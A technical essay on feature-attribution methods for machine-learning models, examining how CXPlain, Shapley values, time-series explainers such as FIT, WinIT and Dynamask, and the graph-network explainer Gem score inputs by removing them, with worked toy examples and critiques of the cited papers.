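If these are cross-entropy losses, the model gives the correct class a probability of 82% with all its inputs, 45% without A and 67% without B. Removing A adds 0.6 to the loss and removing B adds 0.2, so A receives a weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

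The weights are relative, so they don't show how much any input mattered in absolute terms. If masking A and B had raised the loss by only 0.006 and 0.002, the weights would have been the same. And if masking inputs one at a time never raises the loss, perhaps because each input has a substitute among the others, the formula divides zero by zero.

The explainer receives the example and outputs its own three weights. Training compares them with the calculated weights using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the explainer's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is

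0.75 × ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.3) = 0.167 − 0.046 ≈ 0.12

Input C adds no term to the divergence because its calculated weight is zero. If the explainer gives C a weight of 0.1, the divergence still increases, because less weight is left for A and B. Training adjusts the explainer to reduce the average divergence over all examples.

With N examples and p inputs, the calculation takes N × (p + 1) runs of the target model. Schwab and Karlen reduced the number of runs for images by masking small squares instead of single pixels. Each image had 196 squares, so it took 197 runs.

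In the published NeurIPS reviews of *CXPlain* (2019), one reviewer asked why anyone needs the explainer when the calculated weights already give the answer. Schwab and Karlen concede that it isn't needed when the true labels are available, as they are during development. But a bank that has just received a loan application doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay, so it can't calculate the model's loss or the weights that depend on it. The explainer can still estimate those weights, but only from the application, without knowing whether the model's prediction is correct.

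The same reviewer compared the added loss to the kind of partial F statistic used in the usual Granger test. The comparison is apt, but the Granger test fits a new regression without the variable, whereas *CXPlain* keeps the trained model and alters its input. It therefore departs further from Granger's restricted forecast than the 2018 auxiliary predictors did.

### Intervals from many explainers

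An explainer can be wrong about the weights, so Schwab and Karlen train several, each on its own bootstrap sample, which is drawn from the training data at random with repeats. For each input, the score is the median of the explainers' weights, and the width of the interval between the high and low weights measures the uncertainty. If five explainers give A weights of 0.55, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90, its score is 0.75 with a wide interval. Five weights between 0.74 and 0.76 would give about the same score with a narrow interval.

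Schwab and Karlen tested the intervals on 100 unseen images of digits. They ranked the squares of these images by the explainers' scores, and again by how much masking each square changed the model's confidence. The intervals tended to be wider where the two rankings differed more. With five explainers, this relation was already clearly stronger than for random intervals (p < 0.001), and with a hundred it was stronger still.

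The intervals show how much the explainers' estimates of the calculated weights vary. They can't reveal a fault in those weights, because every explainer learns from the same masking rule and loss. If zero is a bad replacement for some input, all the explainers will learn the same error and the interval may be narrow.

### Digits, gorillas and zebras

Schwab and Karlen compared *CXPlain* with other attribution methods on two image classifiers. One distinguished handwritten eights from threes in MNIST images with 99.85% accuracy, and the other distinguished gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73% accuracy. The researchers used each method to select the most important pixels in 100 test images. They then masked the top 10% of pixels in the digits and the top 30% in the photographs, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell.

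Confidence was measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to a class. When p falls from 99% to 50%, the log-odds fall by 4.6. A method that finds the pixels the classifier depends on should cause a large fall.

On the digits, *CXPlain* did about as well as DeepSHAP, which works only with neural networks and was the best of the other methods. A U-net, a network designed to label regions of images, did significantly better as the explainer than a plain multilayer network (p < 0.001). On the photographs, *CXPlain* beat LIME, the best of the other methods there (p < 0.01). Two simple gradient methods did poorly on both the digits and the photographs.

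Once trained, the explainer was about as fast as the gradient methods and far faster than LIME and SHAP, which used 10,000 altered copies of each image. Training the U-net took 499 seconds for the digits and 372 for the photographs, plus the time to calculate the weights. The training is worthwhile for someone who wants thousands of explanations, but not for someone investigating one strange result, who could calculate the weights with 197 runs if the right answer is known.

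Another NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the test favoured *CXPlain* by measuring something close to what its explainer learned to predict. The suspicion is reasonable, because when a classifier is right and masking a square raises its loss, the masking necessarily lowers its confidence in the correct class too. The measures aren't identical, since the test masks many squares together and the training weights come from masking one at a time. But LIME and SHAP are designed for other goals, and their lower scores may partly reflect that.

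Schwab and Karlen also note that SHAP and LIME assigned importance to the wall behind a gorilla, while *CXPlain* assigned it mostly to the animal. They count this as an advantage of their method. But as with the bird picture, the classifier may have used the background, in which case the explanations that included the wall would be better.

### Being right and producing an output

Measuring error against the true answer can hide an input's effect on the model's output, a problem these experiments could hardly reveal. Suppose the true answer is 10, and a model outputs 8 with all its inputs and 12 with one of them masked. The squared error is 4 both times, so the input's contribution is zero, although masking it changed the output by 4.

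One NeurIPS reviewer raised the equivalent case for classifiers. A model classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, with probabilities of 10% for cat, 80% for dog and 10% for fox. Masking the ears changes these to 10% for cat, 10% for dog and 80% for fox. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it stays at 2.30, and the ears are assigned no importance even though masking them changed the prediction. Someone debugging the classifier would want to know about the ears. This can't happen with two classes, since there is only one wrong answer, and both image experiments had two classes.

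If masking an input leaves the output unchanged, the loss can't change either, so an added loss above zero proves that masking affected the output. An added loss of zero doesn't show whether masking had an effect, because the output can change without changing the loss.

Wrong predictions cause a further problem, because an input that pushed the model toward the wrong answer has a negative contribution. Consider a spam filter that adds up the scores of the words in a message to get a total, s, and gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the message is spam. A colleague writes about a raffle at the next meeting. The word "prize" adds 3 to the total, "meeting" subtracts 1 and "lunch" adds nothing. The total is 2, so the filter gives a harmless message an 88% probability of being spam, and its loss is 2.13. Without "prize" the loss would fall to 0.31, and without "meeting" it would rise to 3.05.

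| | prize | meeting | lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the spam score | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Added loss when masked | −1.81 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Weight by the formula | 2.03 | −1.03 | 0 |
| Weight if negatives become zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight from absolute values | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 |

The added losses show that "prize" misled the filter and that "meeting" helped it. Normalization reverses their signs because it divides them by their sum, which is −0.89. As a result, "prize" gets a large positive weight and "meeting" gets a negative one.

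If all the nonzero contributions are negative, the weights even look normal. For example, a model's loss might be 1.0 with all inputs, 0.4 without A, 0.8 without B and 1.0 without C. The formula then gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the same as in the earlier example, even though A now harms the model most instead of helping it most.

Schwab and Karlen describe the weights as lying between 0 and 1, but negative contributions can put them outside that range. Neither of their papers gives a rule for such cases when it sets out the objective. The explainer in *CXPlain* can't output negative weights, because it ends in a softmax, whose outputs are positive and add up to 1. The KL divergence isn't defined for negative weights either, so anyone who implements the method has to choose a rule.

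Setting negative values to zero would attribute the spam prediction entirely to "meeting", the one word that counted against it. Taking absolute values would rank "prize" first but hide that the two words had opposite effects. Schwab and Karlen used absolute values to put the scores of competing methods on a common scale. In their test of the uncertainty intervals, they kept only pixels whose masking lowered the classifier's confidence, which excluded pixels that counted against its prediction.

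Such cases were rare in the image experiments. Among 100 test images, one would expect about three errors from the gorilla classifier and probably none from the digit classifier. They matter more for a third model that Schwab and Karlen explained, a random forest that classified short Twitter messages as positive or negative and was right only 76% of the time. Schwab and Karlen thought the highlighted words looked sensible, but didn't measure the quality of those explanations.

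The reviewer who raised the point about wrong classes also observed that an explainer trained mostly on correct predictions may explain the model's errors poorly. Errors are often the predictions people most want explained.

To score each input's effect on the output, the analyst can measure the loss against the model's own verdict instead of the true answer. For the raffle message, masking "prize" then adds 1.19 to the loss, and masking "meeting" reduces it by 0.08. "Prize" becomes the main reason for the spam verdict, as it should be. In the cat picture, masking the ears would add 2.08. Scores can still be negative, but a negative score now clearly means that the input counts against the verdict. Because this version needs no true answers, the analyst can calculate it for any new example, and the explainer is needed only to save time.

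The original version still suits some purposes. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) treats finding which features account for a model's AUROC of 0.7 as a task in its own right, and recommends such an analysis to banks and their supervisors. The SHAP documentation page *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model* also recommends explaining a model's loss for debugging and monitoring, and states that this requires the true labels. For a developer who wants to repair the spam filter, the −1.81 for "prize" is the most useful number in the table.

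Presenting an accuracy score as an explanation of a model's output causes confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes *CXPlain* as measuring how far an input "causally contributed to the predictive model's output", and in the same sentence defines this contribution as a decrease in error. Schwab and Karlen also equate the two when they describe their method.

### The disclaimer about the world

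Schwab and Karlen write that their scores are causal only in the sense that an input improved the model's predictive performance, and that the scores "do not in any way indicate" a causal relationship in the real world. In the example of the river and the umbrellas, *CXPlain* would rightly give most of the weight to the umbrella count, but this would not mean that umbrellas affect the river.

The earlier paper made a stronger claim in its abstract, which says the method will determine the "factors driving demand for medical prescriptions". The attention factors could at most show which groups of data improved the forecast. If online searches for "hay fever" rise before prescriptions do, the searches may receive a high factor, but discouraging people from searching wouldn't reduce the demand for antihistamines.

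The NeurIPS reviewer who had questioned the need for an explainer worried that readers would misunderstand the model question. Schwab and Karlen had replied to the reviews that they didn't aim to estimate what would happen if an input's value changed. The reviewer accepted this but still feared that most readers of a paper about causal explanations would expect such an estimate.

People use the label "Granger" for different comparisons. Nixtla's *advanced explanations*, a documentation page for the forecasting model TimeGPT, describes an option called "granger" that divides a forecast's movement among its inputs. The option bases the weights on relationships in the historical data, without removing anything from the model's input. Promotions that came before higher sales in the past can therefore receive part of the credit for a forecast even if the model didn't use them. According to the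 page, the same name also refers to a separate analysis of the historical data that involves no forecast.

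## What it means to leave an input out

An analyst can refit a regression without X, but a model that is already trained needs a value for every input. The analyst therefore has to replace the removed input with something, and the input's score depends on the replacement. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including CXPlain, that work by removing inputs. The methods differ in how they remove an input, whether they measure the model's output or its loss, and how they turn the results into one score per input. The earlier examples of the cat's ears and the raffle message showed the difference between output and loss, and the other two choices can change a score just as much.

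### An ice-cream stall and two temperatures

Suppose a stall's daily ice-cream sales equal the noon temperature plus the afternoon temperature, plus noise with variance 1. A model has learned this rule exactly. In summer, each temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 20 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Today both are 22 degrees, so the model predicts 44 sales. An analyst then removes the noon temperature.

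| What the model gets as the noon temperature | Prediction for today | Average squared error over the summer |
|---|---|---|
| the true value | 44 | 1 |
| zero | 22 | 402 |
| its mean, 20 | 42 | 2 |
| draws from its overall distribution, outputs averaged | 42 | 2 |
| draws that fit the afternoon temperature, outputs averaged | 43.8 | 1.19 |
| nothing, because the analyst trains a new model without it | 43.8 | 1.19 |

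The leave-one-out contribution of the noon temperature is therefore anything from 0.19 to 401.

Replacing the noon temperature with zero creates a day with frost at noon and 22 degrees in the afternoon. No summer day looks like that, so the input is off-distribution, meaning unlike any the model was trained on. This model adds correctly whatever the numbers are, but a neural network trained on summer days could output almost anything for such a day, and the score would then reflect the network's unreliable output on unfamiliar inputs.

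Replacing an input with its mean can also create an unrealistic combination of inputs, though less obviously. The mean noon temperature, 20 degrees, is ordinary on its own. But when the afternoon reaches 22, noon is usually about 21.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so 20 is about four standard deviations too low. Drawing noon temperatures from their overall distribution has the same problem, because it ignores the afternoon temperature. Drawing them from their distribution given the afternoon temperature avoids the problem, as does training a new model without noon temperature as an input.

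One can answer Granger's own question, how well one could predict sales without the noon temperature, by training a new model without that input. The mixture of experts used its auxiliary predictors in the same way. But the answer is about the data and the training procedure. A second model trained without an applicant's income might rely on quite different information from the model used to refuse the loan.

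Replacing an input with a fixed value is an intervention on the program, and it shows what the program would output if the input had that value. How informative the result is depends on the value chosen. Suppose an analyst blackens pixels to explain why a classifier read a white digit on a black background as a three and not an eight. The gaps on the left of the three are already black, so blackening them changes nothing and they get no credit, however much the classifier relies on them. Analysts can also intervene without choosing a single value, by drawing replacements from the overall distribution, as KernelSHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, does.

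Averaging the program's output over draws that fit the other inputs gives the output we would expect if we knew everything except this input. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of the data, this is the only way to fill in missing inputs that obeys the laws of probability. This averaging also explains why the last two rows of the table agree. If a model outputs exactly the average sales for each pair of temperatures, averaging its outputs over the noon temperatures that are plausible for a given afternoon temperature gives the average sales for that afternoon temperature. An ideal new model would predict the same number.

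With a less ideal model the two can differ, and conditional draws then give an odd result. Suppose two thermometers always agree and the model reads only one of them. If we replace that reading with a draw conditional on the other thermometer, the draw always equals the true value, so the model's output doesn't change. The score correctly shows that the input adds no information beyond the second thermometer, but it doesn't show that the model depends on that input. Overwriting the input with a different value would show this, but it would create a pair of readings that never occurs.

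Conditional draws are also hard to produce because they require a model of how all the inputs depend on one another. Sultan and Ombao's input dropout avoids this by hiding random inputs while the target model is being trained, so that it learns to treat a zero as "unknown". This method can't be used to explain a model that has already been trained without it.

### FIT, WinIT and Dynamask

Each value in a time series resembles the ones before and after it, so deleting a single value removes little information, and setting it to zero creates a spike. Three methods for time-series models handle this differently.

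Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed FIT (feature importance in time) for models that update a prediction whenever new measurements arrive. FIT keeps the measurement that it is scoring and removes the others that arrived at the same moment. The score is

KL(new prediction ‖ old prediction) − KL(new prediction ‖ prediction with only this measurement added)

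where KL is the divergence that CXPlain uses in training. Suppose a hospital model puts a patient's risk of death at 10%, and at 80% an hour later. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 70%, its score is 1.36 − 0.03, or about 1.34. A blood pressure that would have left the risk at 10% scores zero, and one that would have lowered it to 5% scores −0.54. To fill in the removed measurements, a second network estimates their joint distribution from the patient's history and draws values that fit the one FIT has kept.

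FIT therefore tests whether a measurement alone is enough to explain the change in the prediction. A leave-one-out contribution shows whether the other measurements are enough without it, and the two results can differ greatly.

FIT also compares predictions only at the moment the measurement arrives, so it misses delayed effects. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, developed WinIT to catch them. WinIT scores the value at time a for its effect on the prediction at a later time b by subtracting one removal from another:

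score = effect of removing the series from a to b − effect of removing it from a + 1 to b

Suppose a patient's heart rate jumps at one o'clock and the model's prediction changes at three. Removing the heart rate from noon to three changes the prediction by 0.5, removing it from one to three also changes it by 0.5, and removing it from two to three changes it by 0.1. The noon value scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the one o'clock value scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the credit goes to the jump. Removing only the one o'clock value would have changed the prediction less, because the raised heart rate at two would still be in the input.

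WinIT draws its replacements using the earlier values of all the series, but not the other series' values during the removed stretch. If a second device also records the pulse, the drawn heart rate may contradict that device's readings from the same period. Each replacement is therefore plausible for its own series, but the combination can still be off-distribution.

Leung and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data in which a spike in one of three series changes the label, either at once or two steps later. Each example has 240 values, and one of them is decisive. The table gives the average rank of that value.

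| Method | Immediate effect | Effect after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 1.0 | 168 |
| Replacing single values with draws from the data | 1.0 | 26 |
| Dynamask | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| WinIT | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Dynamask's ranks are flattering, because it gives many values identical scores and the ranking resolves ties in its favour.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, built Dynamask to search for a small set of values that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It gives each value x a mask coefficient m between 0 and 1 and feeds the model

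m × x + (1 − m) × (average of the values around x)

Training adjusts all the coefficients together to keep the model's output close to the original while retaining only a chosen fraction of the input. The analyst can then lower that fraction until the output starts to diverge from the original. The idea comes from image explanation. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes an earlier method in that field that replaced pixels with an average, random noise or a blur.

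Replacing a value with a local average keeps the input smooth but doesn't completely remove the value. If a heart rate runs 72, 120, 74, the average that replaces the 120 is about 89, so roughly a third of the spike remains. For this reason, Covert and colleagues argue that blurring an input this way doesn't truly remove it.

Dynamask adjusts all the coefficients together, so it can find groups of values that matter jointly. In one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's simulations, exactly a third of the values were relevant. Dynamask marked 32% as important, while integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, marked 87%.

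On real data, researchers test a method by removing the values it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's performance drops, so they again have to decide what counts as removing a value. On records of intensive-care patients, Leung and colleagues removed the top 5% of values, along with everything after them in the same series. The mortality model's AUROC fell by 0.098 with WinIT's rankings, 0.068 with Dynamask's and 0.066 with FIT's. When they removed less, WinIT still ranked first, but the order of the gradient methods and the simpler removal methods changed. A benchmark based on removal can therefore favour methods that define removal in a similar way.

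### Two conditions and three toy models

The July 2026 preprint *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* proposes two conditions that any explanation of a forecasting model should meet. On-manifold evaluation requires that a score depend only on how the model behaves on inputs that can occur, so two models that agree on all such inputs must get the same scores. Conditional separation requires a score of zero for any input that adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. This second condition applies Chamberlain's version of Granger's criterion, with the model's forecast in place of Y.

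The preprint tests the methods on forecasts from two successive values, X(1) and X(2):

f₁ = βX(2)

f₂ = βX(2) + γX(1)

f₃ = βX(2) + γ(X(2) − δX(1))

For f₁ and f₂, the data follow X(2) = δX(1) + noise. For f₃ there is no noise, so X(2) = δX(1) and the bracket is always zero. According to the preprint, X(1) should score zero under f₁, where it matters only through X(2), and above zero under f₂. It should also score zero under f₃, which never differs from f₁ on real data.

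| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain and smoothed gradients | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, two versions | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
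| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt Shapley values to sequences, and TS-MULE does the same for LIME.

The f₃ column shows the effect of off-distribution inputs. The plain gradient with respect to X(1) has size γ under f₂ and γδ under f₃, so the scores of 0.50 and 0.25 imply that γ and δ are both 0.5 in size. If both are positive, β is 1, X(1) is 2 and X(2) is 1, then f₁ and f₃ both give 1. If an analyst then replaces X(1) with zero, the input becomes (0, 1), a pair that cannot occur in the data. f₁ still gives 1, but f₃ gives 1.5 because the bracket is no longer zero.

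Whether the score of 0.20 or 0.25 is a mistake depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what information the forecast draws on should treat f₁ and f₃ alike. An engineer worried about a faulty sensor should not, because a false reading of X(1) would change f₃'s forecast but not f₁'s. The preprint's first condition rules out the engineer's question by definition.

The preprint's theorem about SHAP has a gap. A Shapley value averages what an input adds to the result over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. The proof uses a model like f₁ and is meant to show that SHAP credits X(1) whether the hidden inputs are drawn from their overall distribution or from their distribution given the known inputs. This is correct only for the second kind of draw. Suppose all averages are zero, β is 1, δ is 0.5, X(1) is 2 and X(2) is 1.5. If the draws depend on the known inputs, revealing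 X(1) first raises the expected forecast from 0 to 1 and revealing it second adds nothing, so X(1) gets 0.5. If the draws come from the overall distribution, X(1) adds nothing in either order, because f₁ does not use it. KernelSHAP uses draws from the overall distribution, and the preprint's table gives it 0.00. The preprint could have filled the gap with f₃, because the theorem needs only one model on which SHAP fails.

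The zeros for FIT and WinIT do little to show that either method works, since a method that gave every input zero would have the same record. FIT's result is expected because FIT ignores delayed effects. The preprint wrongly describes FIT as hiding the measurement it scores; FIT keeps that measurement and hides the others. WinIT's zeros are harder to explain. If β, γ and δ have the same values and X(1) is normal with variance 1, WinIT's formula should give X(1) an average score of about 0.09 under f₁ and 0.33 under f₂, because removing both values loses more information than removing only the second. There was probably an error in either the draws or the adaptation of WinIT to this task.

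Dynamask is the only method that gives the correct result for all three models, but its result for f₂ is correct only because a score of 0.01 is treated as detecting an effect. In the preprint, the same score counts as an error when TS-MULE assigns it to X(1) under f₁. A cutoff of 0.02 would remove TS-MULE's error but make Dynamask miss the real effect under f₂.

The most serious problem is with the conditional separation condition itself. In the f₃ scenario, X(1) and X(2) determine each other. Once X(1) is known, X(2) adds nothing to the forecast, so by the preprint's condition it should lose its link too, but the preprint's diagram keeps that link. If the condition were applied consistently, neither input would get any credit, even though the forecast depends on no other input.

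### OR, AND and Shapley values

Removing inputs one at a time causes this problem, so no choice of replacement value can fix it. Suppose one bank's model approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has savings or a guarantor, and another bank's model requires both. An applicant has both, and an analyst removes an input by changing it to "no".

| | Either is enough (OR) | Both are necessary (AND) |
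|---|---|---|
| Output lost by removing savings alone | 0 | 1 |
| Output gained by adding savings to neither | 1 | 0 |
| Output lost by removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of savings | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The guarantor's figures are the same. Under OR, each leave-one-out contribution is zero, as if the approval had no cause. Under AND, each input gets full credit, so the contributions add up to twice the output.

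For the Shapley value, the analyst starts from an applicant with neither and adds the inputs in each possible order. Under OR, savings adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Under AND it is the other way round. The average is one half in both cases. For d inputs the formula is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [output with i and the inputs before it − output with only the inputs before it]

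Shapley values add up to the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal values, an input that never contributes gets zero, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their values. Shapley values are the only ones with all of these properties, which is the main reason Covert and colleagues prefer them.

The applicant might want to know that losing either the savings or the guarantor means losing the loan at the second bank but makes no difference at the first. The halves don't show this, but the leave-one-out contributions of 1 and 0 do. Those contributions mislead only when someone reads a zero as "the model doesn't use this" or treats the scores as shares of a total.

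Schwab and Karlen turn the reductions in error into shares. In the mixture-of-experts paper, they write that their definition "naturally resolves" cases in which a combination of features reduces the error, because both experts get equal credit. To test this, suppose that half of all applicants have savings and half have a guarantor, independently. The AND bank approves only those with both. For such an applicant, an auxiliary predictor given only the guarantor input assigns approval a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.69, against zero for a predictor given both inputs. The loss is the same for a predictor given only savings, so each input gets a weight of one half, as they claim.

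At the OR bank, either input alone, such as the guarantor, is enough to predict that the bank will approve the loan, so adding the other does not reduce the error. Both contributions are therefore zero, and the weights are undefined because they are zero divided by zero. A bad replacement value does not cause this, because the auxiliary predictors were trained without the missing input.

Mixing the two cases is worse, because the formula then returns weights that look reasonable. Suppose the model requires savings and a guarantor, but the data record the guarantor twice and the model accepts either record. The applicant loses the loan if savings are removed but keeps it if only one guarantor record is removed, so the weights are 1 for savings and 0 for each record. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The claim therefore fails when one input can replace the other, though it holds when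 both are equally necessary. As Covert and colleagues note, removing inputs one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated inputs that together matter a great deal.

Removing inputs one at a time takes only one evaluation per input, plus one with every input included, whereas exact Shapley values generally require evaluating every subset. For 20 inputs, that is 21 evaluations against about a million. For the 196 squares in Schwab and Karlen's images, it is 197 against about 10⁵⁹. In practice, SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, and a special algorithm computes them quickly for decision trees.

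Removing inputs one at a time takes less computation than computing Shapley values, whether a method measures error or output. Covert and colleagues list methods that compute Shapley values for the loss, and others that remove inputs one at a time and measure the output. Schwab and Karlen, however, attribute the saving to measuring error instead of output, which they say reduces the computation "from factorial to linear".

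Removing pairs of squares is a compromise that would take 19,110 further evaluations for the 196 squares. It would reveal two squares that substitute for each other, but not a group of three.

### Copied series and XOR

The OR problem appears in Granger's original setting when the data contain the same series twice. A model trained without one copy forecasts just as accurately. The two noisy records of a hidden series were a milder case, because they shared much of their information.

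To see the opposite problem, suppose X and Y are independent series of fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1. Let Z(t) be the XOR of X(t−1) and Y(t−1), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Neither series alone helps predict Z, but together they determine it. The table compares this with a case where Z copies X one step later and Y is a duplicate of X. The figures are the bits of information an analyst loses about Z's next value.

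| | X withheld, Y never recorded | X withheld, Y kept | Both withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y duplicates X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z is the XOR of X and Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If X and Y are duplicates that both predict Z, testing each one separately against Z detects the relationship. Testing all the series together misses it, because leaving out one duplicate loses no information while the other remains. If Z is instead the XOR of X and Y, and these are independent fair bits, neither predicts Z alone, so pairwise tests miss both. Testing all the series together detects both and assigns one bit to each, although Z has only one bit of uncertainty in total.

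*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) describes a case in which neuron Y combines a signal from neuron X with its own last state by XOR. The transfer entropy from X to Y is then one bit, which attributes the whole effect to X even though Y's last state matters equally. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) calls this kind of dependence synergistic because it exists only when one also observes the third variable, here Y's past. Transfer entropy removes the information X shares with Y's past, but it adds any synergy between the two to what X contributes by itself.

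James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) conclude in *Information Flows?* that interpreting transfer entropy as a flow of information from one series to another is incorrect. They extend this conclusion to every measure based on conditional mutual information between observed variables, including versions that account for further series. Transfer entropy still measures improved prediction, but if X's past improves the prediction by one bit, it doesn't follow that the bit came from X. Under XOR, only the two inputs together provide that bit.

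Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, measure the strength of a cause by intervening on a known causal graph. They cut the arrow from X to Z and feed Z's mechanism random values drawn from X's distribution, independently of everything else. The strength is the KL divergence between the original joint distribution and the new one. Under XOR, cutting either arrow makes Z a random bit independent of X and Y, so each arrow has a strength of one bit. Cutting both also gives one bit, so these strengths don't add up either. But the measure does separate duplicates. If Z copies X and has no arrow from Y, X's arrow has a strength of one bit and Y has a strength of zero, even if Y is a perfect duplicate of X.

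The measure requires the causal graph, which is usually what an economist or neuroscientist is trying to find. For a trained model, the graph is already known, because the arrows run from the inputs to the output. Feeding independent values through one arrow means replacing that input with draws from its overall distribution. If two input series are identical, this would show which one the model uses. The test works only because the draws make the two series differ, which they never do in the data, so it has to use off-distribution inputs.

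## Deriving ground-truth explanations for graph neural networks

A GNN accepts graphs with any number of edges, so an analyst can delete an edge without putting something in its place, as they would have to when removing an input from a bank's model. Gem, a method for explaining GNNs by Lin and colleagues, deletes edges from training graphs until only a small subgraph is left. It treats that subgraph as the correct explanation and trains a second network to find similar subgraphs in new graphs.

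Many GNNs, including the graph convolutional networks (GCNs) that Gem explains, scale each message by the number of neighbours, so deleting an edge can also rescale the messages that remain. Suppose a node averages messages of 3, 6 and 9, which gives 6. Taking the edge that carries the 9 out of the graph gives 4.5, but setting that message to zero and still dividing by three gives 3. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that "deleting an edge" can mean either. Gem takes the edge out of the graph, so an edge's score also includes the effect of rescaling the remaining messages.

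### From single edges to a subgraph

Gem defines the causal contribution of an edge e as

contribution of e = loss without e − loss with all edges

The loss is the target GNN's training loss, usually cross-entropy, which compares the GNN's output with the true label. This is the added loss from CXPlain, applied to edges instead of image squares.

Lin and colleagues then extend Granger's idea from one edge to a subgraph. In principle, a subgraph counts as the cause of a prediction if

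p(prediction | subgraph) = p(prediction | computation graph)

An edge has a high contribution if removing it makes the prediction worse, whereas the equation requires the subgraph to be sufficient on its own. The edges with the highest contributions may not be sufficient, because two edges that can replace each other both score zero, like the savings and the guarantor at the OR bank.

Lin and colleagues also point out that contributions in a graph depend on one another. Because of cycles, for example, a node can be both a direct neighbour of the target and two steps away from it. They therefore add rules that suit the type of data. In chemistry, an explanation should be a functional group, a set of atoms bonded together, so its edges must be connected. In a graph of the cells in a tissue sample, an explanation may include several separate groups of cells, so they drop this rule in Gem.

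The distillation algorithm has four steps:

1. Delete each edge in turn, record its contribution and put it back.
2. Sort the edges from the lowest contribution to the highest.
3. Go through the list and try to delete each edge permanently. If the explanation must be connected, keep only the largest connected piece of what remains. If the loss does not rise, the deletion stands. If it rises, restore the edge and record the rise as its weight.
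4. If more than k edges remain, delete those with the lowest weights until k are left, again keeping only the largest piece where necessary.

Suppose a GNN classifies molecules as toxic or harmless. One toxic molecule has a ring of three atoms, P, Q and R, and a tail that runs from R through S to T. With all five bonds, the GNN's loss on this molecule is 0.20.

| Bond deleted | Loss | Contribution |
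|---|---|---|
| R–S | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| S–T | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| P–Q | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Q–R | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| P–R | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Step 3 starts with the bond R–S. Deleting it splits the molecule into the ring and the pair S–T. Keeping only the largest piece, the ring, removes S–T too, although the contribution of S–T was positive. The loss for the ring alone is 0.15, which is below 0.20, so the step removes both bonds.

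The algorithm then compares the loss without each remaining bond with the new loss. The loss is 0.55 without P–Q, 0.75 without Q–R and 0.95 without P–R. All three bonds stay, with weights of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. If k is 3, the distilled subgraph is the ring. If k is 2, the algorithm deletes only P–Q.

Recalculating the loss after each deletion partly solves the problem of substitutes. If either of two bonds is enough for the prediction, the algorithm deletes the first and keeps the second, because deleting both would raise the loss. The subgraph then contains only one of two equally good bonds, determined by their order in the list.

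The printed algorithm reverses the sign of the weights. It subtracts the loss after the deletion from the loss before, so the three bonds in the ring would have weights of −0.40, −0.60 and −0.80. It then deletes edges in ascending order, starting with P–R, the most useful. It also keeps deleting as long as the subgraph has k edges or more, so it ends with k − 1. With k = 2, it would keep only P–Q, the least useful bond.

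Both are almost certainly errors in the write-up. The conference slides by Lin and colleagues describe keeping the "top-K most important edges", which matches the main text of the paper. Subgraphs without their most useful edges would also have been very unlikely to score as well as the distilled subgraphs did in the experiments.

When the GNN gives a wrong answer, the bonds that caused the error have negative contributions, as "prize" did in the raffle message, so the algorithm deletes them. The remaining bonds support the correct answer and do not explain the answer the GNN gave.

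### The trained explainer

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that, as with CXPlain, a separate explainer network is unnecessary for examples with known labels. The explainer is for new graphs, whose labels are unknown.

The explainer receives the edges of the computation graph and a label for each node's position. To explain the prediction for one node, Gem labels that node 0, its neighbours 1, their other neighbours 2, and so on. Without these labels, the explainer could not identify which node's prediction to explain. For a predicted link between two nodes, Gem labels every node with its distance from each end of the link. When the GNN classifies whole graphs, there is no target node, so Gem uses the Weisfeiler–Lehman algorithm, which repeatedly combines each node's label with its neighbours' labels, so that nodes with different surroundings usually end up with different labels.

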